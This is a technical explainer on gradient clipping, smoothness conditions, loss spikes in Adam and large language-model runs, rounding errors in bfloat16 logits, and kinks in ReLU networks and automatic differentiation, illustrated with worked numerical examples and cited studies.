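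Zhang and colleagues used the same trade-off to prove how slow a fixed rate can be. They paired an exponentially steep function, which forces η to be small, with a nearly flat one, on which a small η needs many steps. If Δ is the gap between the initial and the lowest loss, reaching a gradient of norm ε with a fixed rate can take on the order of L₁MΔ/ε² steps, up to a logarithmic factor in M. For clipped descent the main term is L₀Δ/ε², which does not depend on M, so a bad enough starting point makes the advantage of clipping arbitrarily large.

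### Measurements on language models

The condition came from experiments with an LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, on the Penn Treebank text dataset. Every five steps during the first pass over the data, Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient norm and estimated the curvature from how much the gradient changed along the next step. With the standard recipe, a learning rate of 30 with clipping at 0.25, the gradient norm and curvature rose and fell together. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) reports that the curvature late in training could be 1,000 times smaller than at initialization.

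The correlation was much weaker when the LSTM was trained without clipping at a learning rate of 2. It was absent when ResNet20, an image classifier, was trained with the standard recipe, but appeared with clipping and a large learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clipping lets a run pass through sharply curved regions, whereas an unclipped run remains stable only if it stays where the curvature hardly varies. The measurements therefore describe the part of the surface that each optimizer visits.

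They also checked the size of the predicted benefit on a smaller LSTM. They estimated ML₁ + L₀ at 25 for the unclipped run and L₀ at 5 for the clipped run, so the unclipped run's gradients should have been about five times larger. The measured ratio was about three, which is reasonable agreement for a theory without noise, though this is a single comparison on a model that is tiny by current standards.

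### Other norms, and a correction

Later work replaced the Euclidean norm. Muon's steps have a fixed spectral norm (largest singular value), and the largest entry of a sign descent step has a fixed magnitude. *Gluon* (Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave each layer its own norm and its own L₀ and L₁. On a small GPT-style model and an image classifier, the fitted L₀ was close to zero in every layer, while the curvature differed a lot between layers. If L₀ is zero, the safe learning rate is proportional to 1/G everywhere, so steps have constant length. Muon takes such steps, as does Scion, a related method that normalizes every layer. The step lengths derived in *Gluon* nearly matched values that other researchers had found by tuning. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that layer-specific norms fit the measured curvature of a 124-million-parameter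 model better than the Euclidean norm does.

*Generalized Gradient Norm Clipping & Non-Euclidean (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Pethick, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends clipping to sign and spectral updates so that their constant-length steps don't overshoot near a minimum. The steps keep a constant length while the gradient is large and shrink in proportion to it when it is small. With exact gradients, the loss falls at every step if η is at most 1/(L₀ + cL₁). For the fifty-step model with c = 1, this limit is 0.0054, about 1,500 times the largest safe fixed rate without clipping. The limit is conservative, since η = 0.1 also worked.

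In practice nobody knows L₀ and L₁ in advance. Okazaki, Yagishita and Hino (2026), in *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-smooth Problems*, use each observed curvature to rule out pairs of values and take the longest step that the remaining pairs allow. Their method needs about as many steps as one that is given the constants. However, the proof requires exact gradients, and they tested the method on logistic regression and phase retrieval, not on neural networks. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) proves that when the surface is convex and the gradient noise is light-tailed, a large L₁ adds only a separate term to the number of steps.

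The main correction concerns the start of training. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, point out that the gradient norm sometimes rises during the first steps. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness would then call for shrinking the learning rate, while in practice nearly everyone raises it, which is called warm-up. They bound the curvature by the loss instead:

‖H(θ)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(L(θ) − L*),

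where L* is the lowest possible loss. As the loss falls, the permitted learning rate rises. In language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the estimated curvature fell roughly in a straight line with the loss for much of early training. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) reports a similar relationship in a small image classifier and a character-level language model, with extremely high curvature at the very beginning.

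Neither condition holds for networks without some restriction on the weights. For example, a network with two one-weight layers and loss ½(uv − 1)² has zero loss and zero gradient at u = 100 and v = 0.01, but the curvature there is about 10,000. The curvature grows without limit as u increases and v shrinks to keep uv = 1. Weight decay, or keeping the layers at similar sizes, excludes such points. Alimisis and colleagues proved that, with such restrictions, their condition holds for several simple architectures, while (L₀, L₁)-smoothness can still fail for two-layer networks. Their condition describes the early phase, in which curvature falls, but does not explain the progressive sharpening that follows.

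### The bias that clipping introduces

When gradients are exact, clipping changes only the length of each step, so the optimizer still reaches the minimum. It may take longer, because covering a distance R takes at least R/(ηc) steps. With noisy gradients, the average of the clipped gradients can differ from the true gradient in both length and direction.

With the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10 and batches of one, the gradients at the minimum are 3, 2, 1 and −6. Clipping at c = 1 turns them into 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the parameter drifts down to the median, 2.5, much as it does under sign descent. With c = 3 it settles around 3, and with c of 6 or more clipping causes no bias. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter but does not move the resting point. With batches of two different examples, the noise at the minimum happens to be symmetric, so clipping does not change the resting point.

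Koloskova and colleagues proved that this bias can leave clipped SGD at a point where the true gradient has a norm on the order of min(σ, σ²/c), however small the learning rate. Here σ² is the variance of the noise and c is the clipping threshold. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the noise. A higher threshold reduces the bias but allows longer steps at a cliff.

One such assumption is that the noise disappears wherever the true gradient is zero, as it does in a model large enough to fit every training example exactly. Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, assume that the squared norm of a single example's gradient averages at most ρ times the squared norm of the true gradient. A batch size proportional to ρ then removes the bias. If noise with standard deviation σ remains,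 the error is about σ/√B + σ²/(cB) for batch size B. This second case is more realistic for language-model pretraining, where large batches reduce the bias but don't eliminate it, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty and the loss stays well above zero.

### Fixed, adaptive and per-tensor thresholds

Using a single fixed threshold for the whole gradient has two weaknesses. Gradient norms change during training, so a threshold that rarely clips gradients early on may clip them constantly later, or the reverse. And if one weight matrix has a huge gradient, global clipping shrinks the gradients of all the others. Adaptive methods address the first problem by setting the threshold from recent norms, and per-tensor methods address the second by giving each weight matrix or vector its own threshold.

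Spectral clipping limits each singular value of a gradient matrix separately. The soft version replaces a singular value s by s/√(1 + (s/τ)²), where τ is the threshold. With τ = 1, the singular values 100 and 0.1 become about 1 and 0.0995. Norm clipping at 1 would give 1 and 0.001, and Muon would set both to about 1.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, compared these approaches on a mixture-of-experts language model with 19 billion parameters. They trained the model with each method for 5,000 steps, or 84 billion tokens, processing the gradients at each step before passing them to AdamW. Their own method, CAST, combines spectral clipping with a threshold for each matrix that follows its recent history. Between steps 501 and 5,000, they counted a gradient spike whenever the norm before clipping exceeded twice the median norm of the previous 100 steps.

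| Method | Gradient spikes | Steps with norm above 1 | Largest norm | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global norm, fixed at 1 | 38 | 10 | 15.2 | 1.8962 |
| By value, fixed at 0.1 | 58 | 22 | 5.0 | 1.9022 |
| Global norm, adaptive (ZClip) | 75 | 52 | 918.8 | 1.8937 |
| Relative to weight size (AGC) | 52 | 25 | 3.9 | 1.8856 |
| Per tensor, adaptive (AdaGC) | 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.8872 |
| Spectral, fixed at 0.1 | 22 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8864 |
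| Spectral, falling from 10 to 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8947 |
| Spectral, adaptive (CAST) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8738 |

The two methods with an adaptive threshold for each tensor or matrix had by far the fewest spikes. ZClip, which adapts a single global threshold, had twice as many spikes as the fixed threshold. The norms were measured before clipping, so the differences reflect the parameters each method reached, which depend partly on how earlier clipping changed Adam's averages.

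Methods with fewer spikes did not always reach a lower loss. AGC had 52 spikes and AdaGC had six, but AGC ended with a slightly lower validation loss. A variant of CAST with a fixed threshold also had only six spikes, but its validation loss of 1.9215 was the highest of all 13 runs, and its gradient norm exceeded 1 on 194 steps. Li and colleagues ran each method once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. They also counted only gradient spikes, which need not coincide with loss spikes. CAST needed 7.2% fewer steps than AdaGC to reach the same training loss, but each step took about 2% longer than with fixed spectral clipping.

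### Where clipping does not help

Norm clipping can limit the damage from outliers by shortening the step, but it doesn't correct the step's direction. At θ = 6 in the four-point example, the data point 10 gives a gradient of −4. Even if this gradient is clipped to −1, the step still moves the parameter away from the minimum.

Clipping does not fix a badly conditioned valley either. With curvatures of 100 and 1, the gradient at the point (1, 1) is (100, 1). Clipping it to norm 1 leaves about (1, 0.01), which makes the step along the flat direction a hundred times smaller. Progress in that direction remains slowed for as long as the steep direction keeps the gradient norm above the threshold.

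Clipping also does not make a learning rate above the stability threshold safe. If the target of the fifty-step model is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the curvature at the minimum is 643, so η must be below 0.0031 for stability. With η = 0.1 and clipping at 1, a run started at w = 1.0237 no longer overflows, but it ends up alternating forever between w = 0.973 and w = 1.073. The output switches between about 0.25 and 34, a failure that checking only for overflow would miss.

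Clipping does nothing where gradients are too small, as they can be next to a true jump in the loss or in a recurrent network whose gradients vanish. Pascanu and colleagues tested clipping on vanishing gradients with a task in which a recurrent network had to report the order of two symbols far apart in a long sequence. Clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, but SGD failed beyond 20 steps with or without it. Adding a penalty for gradients that shrink as they are backpropagated through time raised the success rate to 100% for sequences of up to 200 steps.

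## Loss spikes in Adam and in large training runs

Large training runs that clip their gradients still have loss spikes, sudden jumps of the training loss that usually subside within a few steps. A spike needs neither a cliff nor gradient noise. Plain gradient descent on two parameters can produce one:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The minima lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, pictures this curve as the floor of a valley with steep walls at the ends and gentler ones in the middle. On the floor, the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which has its minimum value of 2 at w₁ = w₂ = 1. With η = 0.95 the stability threshold 2/η is 2.11, so only a short stretch around the middle is stable. A run that starts at (1.6, 0.4) goes as follows.

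| Step | w₁ | w₂ | w₁w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.015 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.008 | 2.26 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps because each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the one before. It then drops below its starting value and keeps falling unevenly while the curvature settles at 2.01.

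The spike itself causes the recovery. If e is the error w₁w₂ − 1, each step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − (ηe)². While the error is small, this factor is close to 1 and the optimizer hardly moves along the valley. At step 2 the error is −1.14, so the factor is −0.16 and the difference shrinks from 1.32 to −0.22. This puts the optimizer near the middle of the valley, where η = 0.95 is stable. At η = 1.5 the threshold is 1.33, so no part of the valley is stable, and the loss from the same start passes one million at the fifth step.

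### How Adam spikes on a surface with constant curvature

The curvature varies in the two-parameter model, but Adam can spike even when the curvature is constant. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Adam on the loss ½θ², on which gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and learning rates far below 2, the loss fell steadily for a while and then shot up. Whatever the learning rate, the effective step size η/√v̂ had reached about 38, the momentum threshold for a curvature of 1, just before each spike.

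As the parameter approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink, and then v does too, so the effective step size grows until it crosses the threshold. The gradients then start to grow again, which should raise v and shorten the steps, but at first they are too small to affect v, which averages over many steps.

A simplified case without momentum, where the threshold for η/√v is 2, shows how long the delay can be. Suppose β₂ = 0.99 and the gradient is a millionth of √v when η/√v crosses the threshold. For the next 54 steps, v keeps falling by about 1% per step, as if the gradient were zero. By the time the gradient reaches √v, the effective step size is 2.62 and each step multiplies the error by −1.62. At that point v stops falling but does not yet rise. To double v in a single step, the gradient has to be about 10 times √v. The factor is 32 at β₂ = 0.999 and 4.6 at β₂ = 0.95, so a larger β₂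 allows a higher spike before Adam corrects itself.

In one run by Bai and colleagues, training crossed the threshold at step 782, but v kept decaying until step 845. The gradients were then large enough to raise v, which lowered the effective step size and let the loss recover. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradients closely, and the run showed small oscillations instead of spikes. They proved that Adam without momentum, if started far enough from the minimum of this quadratic, goes through the whole cycle of decay, instability and recovery. Lowering the learning rate as a power of the step number t, more slowly than 1/t, does not prevent the instability if β₂ is close enough to 1, because v can decay exponentially.

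Gradient noise makes this cycle less likely in real training. Noisy gradients stay sizable even at a minimum, and v cannot stay far below their mean square for long. The cycle can therefore occur only if some parameters' gradients become small on nearly every batch. Bai and colleagues saw this in a language model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where the gradients of some layers shrank shortly before a spike. Reducing β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent. In a smaller network trained on full batches, raising ε to 0.1 at the onset of the spike removed it, as expected if the spike is caused by dividing by a √v̂ that has become too small.

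### Curvature along the gradient

When the sharpness crosses the threshold, the loss does not have to rise at once. To second order, a gradient descent step changes the loss by

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg,

which is positive only if the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg/‖g‖², exceeds 2/η. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, η = 0.03 is unstable, since the threshold is 67. But at x = 0.001 and y = 1 the gradient is (0.1, 1), which points mostly along the flat direction, and the curvature along it is only 2. The loss falls for four steps while x doubles at each one, and starts to rise at the fifth.

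Bai and colleagues use the same quantity for Adam, with the preconditioned Hessian in place of H. In a small network trained with Adam on full batches, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the threshold 10 times, but the loss spiked only seven times, and only when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded it. In another network, the sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179, but the spike began at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too.

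Like the curvature along the step that Lee and Lee measure, this quantity is more useful for diagnosing a spike than for predicting one. It is also noisy when measured on small batches. In a transformer with 10 million parameters, Bai and colleagues matched all seven spikes by requiring the curvature to exceed the threshold at three consecutive steps. But one of those steps comes after the step being tested, so the test can't warn of a spike in time.

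### Which settings of β₁ and β₂ cause spikes

If a slow v causes spikes, lowering β₂ should prevent them, but how low β₂ must be depends on β₁. In *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) mapped this dependence for six small networks: two transformers for modular arithmetic, a character-level language model, two image classifiers and an autoencoder. They trained each with AdamW at many combinations of β₁ and β₂, keeping everything else fixed, including the random seed, and recorded whether the loss kept spiking periodically.

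In all six networks, the boundary between spiky and calm settings was close to

1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁),

with the spikes on the side of larger β₂. When they fitted a power of 1 − β₁ instead, the exponents ranged from 0.75 to 1.05. Since a running average reaches back about 1/(1 − β) steps, a linear boundary means that spikes depend on the ratio between the memories of v and m.

On the quadratic loss ½x², the boundary has a very different shape, roughly 1 − β₂ = 15.6(1 − β₁)³. At β₁ = 0.9, the fitted boundary on the quadratic is at β₂ ≈ 0.987, so the common choice of 0.95 does not produce spikes. For the modular-division transformer, the boundary is at about 0.73, so 0.95 is well inside the region where spikes occur. Choosing β₂ by testing Adam on a quadratic would therefore give a value that still causes spikes in this network.

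The linear boundary returns for a steeper toy loss, |x|ⁿ with n above 2. Its curvature falls to zero at the minimum, so the threshold rises as the parameter approaches, while the decay of v raises the effective step size. Whether a spike follows depends on which rises faster. For n = 3 and β₁ = 0.9, the formulas of Tang and colleagues predict spikes when β₂ is between 0.76 and about 0.93. At higher β₂, v decays too slowly for the effective step size to catch up with the threshold, and at lower β₂, the run settles into small, rapid oscillations.

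The boundary at 0.76 is the one that corresponds to real networks. Its coefficient is

C ≈ 12(n − 2)/(3n − 4),

a formula fitted to simulations, for which no full derivation exists yet. The networks have no calm region at very large β₂ because their curvature does not vanish at the minimum.

Inside the spiky region, Tang and colleagues found that the gaps between spikes tend to lengthen as β₂ approaches 1, whereas Bai and colleagues saw fewer spikes at lower β₂ in the 187-million-parameter model. Both could be true if a lower β₂ also makes spikes so small that they disappear in the noise of a large run, but neither study tested this.

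### The flat core and steep wall of cross-entropy

Networks behave like the steeper toy loss because they are usually trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models. On an example that the model confidently gets right, cross-entropy is about e⁻ᵐ, where the margin m is the correct answer's score minus the runner-up's. Margins change roughly in proportion to how far the parameters move, so the loss changes roughly exponentially with that distance.

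Two training examples are enough to show the resulting shape. Suppose both have a margin of 10, and a move of length s along some direction lowers one margin by 1,000s and raises the other by the same amount. The average loss is

L(s) = ½[log(1 + e^(−10 + 1000s)) + log(1 + e^(−10 − 1000s))].

The curvature is 45 at the minimum, s = 0. The loss is still close to a parabola at s = 0.001, but at s = 0.005 the curvature is 73 times as large as at the minimum. Beyond s = 0.01, one of the two examples is misclassified and the loss grows only linearly.

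Given the curvature at the minimum, gradient descent is stable there at learning rates up to 0.044. With η = 0.04, a run that stays close to the minimum converges. But a single step from s = 0.005, where the loss is 0.0034, lands at s = −0.129, where the loss is 59. The Hessian at the minimum does not reveal this jump because it describes only the flat core.

Tang and colleagues measured the loss along the preconditioned gradient direction shortly before spikes and found a core and a wall in all six networks. In the modular-division transformer, the loss grew roughly as distance to the power 2.2 in the core and 10.9 on the wall. The core had narrowed during training to about the width of a typical Adam update, so ordinary updates could reach the wall. If the rates at which a move changes the margins follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the quadratic approximation fails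 at a distance of about 1/σ. The measured width was consistent with this prediction.

The measured wall exponents, 6.5 to 10.9, give values of C between 3.5 and 3.7, close to the observed boundaries. But this is a weak test of the theory, because the formula gives 3.4 for n = 6 and never exceeds 4 for any n. It is also unclear how far the explanation extends to language-model pretraining. The derivation assumes the model makes confident predictions on nearly all of its training examples, and no model can predict the next word of fresh text that confidently.

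### Spikes in a 375-billion-parameter run

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) gives the most detailed public record of loss spikes in a large run. The largest of its six language models is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion per token. The team trained it with AdamW on 15.1 trillion tokens, in two phases with different data. The settings were conventional (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and gradient clipping at a norm of 1), except that the learning rate stayed at its peak after warm-up instead of decaying.

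To count spikes, the K2 Team compared the loss at each step with its median over a preceding window of 1% of the run. They divided the difference by a robust estimate of the usual fluctuation, based on the median absolute deviation, to get a score. A spike episode begins when the score exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example the loss reached 1.07 against a median of 0.89, a score of about 15. This implies a usual fluctuation of about 0.012, so any loss above about 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

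Training often resumed from an earlier checkpoint, so some branches never contributed to the final model. The table shows the number of spike episodes on these discarded branches and on the kept ones. A jump back of more than 250 steps counts as a rollback.

| Model | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
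| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

Many spikes did no lasting damage. The 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes on its final path but needed only one rollback. In the first phase of the 375B run, half of the episodes on the final path lasted four steps or fewer. The count of discarded episodes overstates the number of separate problems, because a spike that recurs in several replays of the same steps counts each time.

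Other spikes would have ruined the run. On one discarded branch, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. Engineers and an automatic monitor rolled the 375B run back 40 times, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The longest went back 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

The worst trouble came near the end of the first phase. Around step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Across ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before it got past the spikes with a rollback to step 200,000.

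A checkpoint stores the parameters and Adam's running averages, so a run that keeps failing from the same checkpoint may have been unstable before the loss visibly jumped. Over the 3,500 replayed steps, small numerical differences probably accumulated and led the run to a slightly different state. That would explain why a deep rollback worked after ten shallow ones had failed, although the K2 Team did not test this explanation.

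The gradient norm gave almost no warning of a spike. The K2 Team modeled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, using the gradient norm over the preceding 100 steps. Only the norm over the last ten steps helped predict a spike. When its logarithm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Spikes began on at most about 0.13% of steps in the first phase, so even a rise of two standard deviations left the chance below 0.5% per step. The rise may also be the beginning of the spike itself.

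This does not rule out a stale second-moment estimate as the cause, because the unusually small gradients that would come before such a spike are in some layers, and the norm of the whole gradient can hide them. But the run still had spikes with β₂ = 0.95, the kind of lower value recommended to prevent stale estimates.

Spikes also continued late into training. In the runs with a constant learning rate, between 43% and 67% of episodes fell in the first 40% of the schedule, compared with 91% for the 0.9B model, whose learning rate decayed. The K2 Team suspect that the long constant phase caused the late spikes, but the 0.9B model also differs in size, vocabulary and amount of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

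### Late divergence from rounding error

Some runs look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate without recovering. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures time-bomb spikes and traces them to rounding in the output layer.

The output layer of a language model gives every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary. SGD therefore doesn't tend to shift the average logit by changing the output layer's average weights.

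Adam breaks this balance by rescaling each entry separately. For example, steady gradients of −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three words sum to zero, but Adam turns them into steps of about η, −η and −η, so the average weight moves by −η/3 at every step. Over a long run, this drift can make the logits very large.

The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but models usually compute their logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. Between 128 and 256, the format can represent only whole numbers. Suppose two words have logits of 2.25 and 1.75, which makes the first word 1.65 times as likely as the second. If both logits drift upward by 200, they become 202.25 and 201.75, both round to 202, and the model assigns the two words equal probability.

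To test whether rounding causes the failure, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed this layer entirely in bfloat16 failed first. Those that kept a 32-bit copy of the weights but computed in bfloat16 failed later. All five seeds remained stable with 32-bit arithmetic throughout the layer, even though their logits also grew. The rounding error had increased by orders of magnitude before each failure.

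Any one of three remedies prevented these failures: using SGD with momentum for the output layer alone, subtracting the average output weights after every step, or adding the z-loss, an older method that penalizes large logits. All three kept the rounding error small without requiring 32-bit arithmetic. But in a separate sweep with 404-million-parameter models, every tuned AdamW variant failed at the highest learning rate, including those combined with the other two remedies, while SGD with momentum stayed stable.

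The experiments used unusually high learning rates to provoke failures in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the experiments on time-bomb spikes also used no weight decay, although weight decay delays these spikes. It is therefore unknown how often rounding causes failures at ordinary settings. Rounding probably does not explain most of the spikes in *K2-Horizon*, because they were brief, though the 375B model computed in bfloat16.

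### Data as a trigger

The usual response to a loss spike is to return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that came just before the spike. Google did this in 2022 while training PaLM, a large language model, and it worked. But when Google replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not return. The batches seem to have caused spikes only when the model was in a particular state.

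*K2-Horizon* contains a similar comparison. The 7B and 32B models were trained on the same batches at every step, yet the 7B had 509 spike episodes and the 32B had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches and had 226 and 33 episodes. The data alone therefore does not determine how often a run spikes. These comparisons don't show why one model spiked more often than the other, because the models in each pair differ in size or architecture, and those in the first pair also differ in learning rate.

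In models with brief loss spikes, Chen and colleagues found that leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes but made the models learn less well. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Adding learnable scaling factors to the normalization layers worked better than skipping batches, greatly reducing the spikes in all five pairs of runs with the same data and seeds.

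Corrupted data can also damage a stable network. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data of an image classifier. Even when the optimizers used gradient clipping, the classifier lost 28 to 76 percentage points of test accuracy in each of the last two stretches. Clipping limits the size of each step, but many small steps toward fitting random labels still add up to a large change in the weights.

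They also let a language-model agent rewrite the optimizer's code during the run, without telling it about the corruption. The agent lost 50 points in the first stretch and 66 in the second. Between those two stretches, it wrote a filter that holds back batches whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones. After tuning the filter, it lost 12 points in the third stretch and none in the fourth. Such a filter works well when a high loss means bad data. In ordinary language-model training, a high loss can also mean rare or difficult text, which may be why leaving out high-loss tokens slowed learning in the other study.

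### Established causes and open disputes

Researchers have established several sufficient causes by changing one factor at a time. Adam's second-moment estimate can cause spikes on its own, since it causes them even on a quadratic, where curvature is constant. Curvature that varies along a valley can cause spikes without Adam, as in the two-parameter model. Rounding in the output layer can end a long run, at least in small models at high learning rates. Corrupted batches can undo much of what a classifier has learned.

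Researchers still disagree about which of these causes dominates in large language-model runs. An older hypothesis is that spikes come from the loss surface, because regions of lower loss tend to curve more sharply. Bai and colleagues show that this cannot be the whole explanation, but they expect the surface and the preconditioner to act together at scale and have no reliable way to separate their effects. Farid also treats the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem. *K2-Horizon* documents when spikes occurred in far more detail than why, and it reports no measurements of preconditioned curvature or of rounding error in the logits.

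It is also unclear whether every spike should be prevented. Bai and colleagues describe some spikes as harmless or even beneficial and others as damaging, but cannot yet reliably tell which are which. Engineers could test a spike's cause more directly if it recurred when they restarted training from a checkpoint. In the 375B run, they could have replayed the fifty steps after step 199,500 with a larger ε, a 32-bit output layer or different batches, making one change at a time to see which removed the spike.

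## Kinks and jumps in the loss

At a kink, the loss is continuous but its slope changes suddenly, as the slope of |x| does at zero. At a jump, the loss itself changes suddenly. The gradient is missing or misleading at these points, whereas on a cliff the slope is steep but finite and the gradient describes it correctly.

Networks that use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), have many kinks because ReLU's slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1 at z = 0. A network made only of continuous operations has no jumps, but the loss can jump if it depends on a simulated collision or a count of wrong answers, or if a tiny change in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model sends a token to a different subnetwork.

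### A fixed step bounces at a kink

The gradient of |x| is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so SGD moves by η at every step. With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 0.73, it reaches 0.03 after seven steps, overshoots to −0.07 and then alternates between these two points forever, with an average loss of 0.05, or η/2. In a smooth bowl, SGD's steps shrink as it nears the minimum.

Adam does not solve this problem, because every squared gradient is 1, so v̂ stays at 1 and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. Lowering the learning rate helps, since halving η halves the average loss. For the run to converge, η has to shrink toward zero, but not too quickly. If η starts at 0.1 and halves after every step, the steps add up to only 0.2, and the run stops at 0.53.

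Measuring the curvature does not predict the bounce. The second derivative of |x| is zero at both 0.03 and −0.07, so the stability threshold would seem to allow any learning rate. But replacing |x| with the smooth function √(x² + δ²) rounds off the kink and gives a curvature of 1/δ at the minimum. With δ = 0.001, gradient descent is stable there only if η is below 0.002.

Quasi-Newton methods have more trouble with kinks because they estimate curvature from the change in the gradient between two points, then divide the gradient by that estimate to get the next step. For example, the gradient of |x| changes by 2 between −0.07 and 0.03, a distance of 0.1, so the curvature estimate is 20 and the next step has length 0.05. The following points are −0.02, 0.005, −0.0075 and −0.00125, and the estimate doubles with each step, from 20 to 160. The last two points are on the same side of the kink,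 where the gradient is constant, so the next estimate is zero and the method has to divide by zero. Practical versions often still make progress because they have safeguards, such as a line search that tries several step lengths. But a line search compares loss values, which are unreliable on small batches.

### Subgradients and automatic differentiation

A subgradient takes the place of the slope at a kink. For a convex function, it is the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above the graph. At zero, the subgradients of |x| are all the numbers from −1 to 1, and those of ReLU are all the numbers from 0 to 1.

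This definition fails for −ReLU(x), which bends downward at zero and has no such line there. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025) use this function in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* to show why most standard optimization theory does not cover even the simplest ReLU networks. The Clarke subdifferential is broader. It contains the limits of the gradients at nearby smooth points and everything between those limits, which for −ReLU at zero is the range from −1 to 0. A point is Clarke critical if this set contains zero. The minimum of |x| is Clarke critical, but so is the kink of −ReLU, even though the loss falls to the right of it.

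Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. The usual libraries set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, a valid subgradient. But the chain rule can combine valid subgradients into a wrong derivative. Kakade and Lee (2019), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, give three ways to write the function x:

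f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

f₃(x) = 10f₁(x) − 9f₂(x)

The correct derivative is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, both ReLU terms in f₂ contribute zero to the derivative, so TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0 for f₂ and therefore 10 for f₃. Setting the slope of ReLU at zero to ½ would fix both, but no single slope works for every program. For example, x can also be written as ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), for which the slope s would have to satisfy s² + s = 1, or s ≈ 0.618.

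An optimizer minimizing f₂ would stop if it landed exactly on x = 0, although the true slope there is 1. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, call such places artificial critical points.

This problem disappears if every neuron has its own bias, an adjustable constant added to its input. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) proved in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* that automatic differentiation is then correct wherever the network is differentiable, and returns a Clarke subgradient everywhere else. With biases, f₂ becomes ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂). The two kinks can now move apart, so the function now has a kink at x = b₁ = b₂ = 0, and zero is a valid subgradient there. Fully connected layers usually have a separate bias for each neuron, but convolutional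 layers usually don't, because many of their outputs share one bias.

### Why theory says kinks are harmless

The set of points where automatic differentiation can go wrong has zero volume in parameter space, just as a line has zero area in a plane, so a random starting point misses it with probability one. A later step can land on one of these points only for exceptional learning rates. On f₂, for example, a first step from x = 0.73 reaches zero only if η is exactly 0.73.

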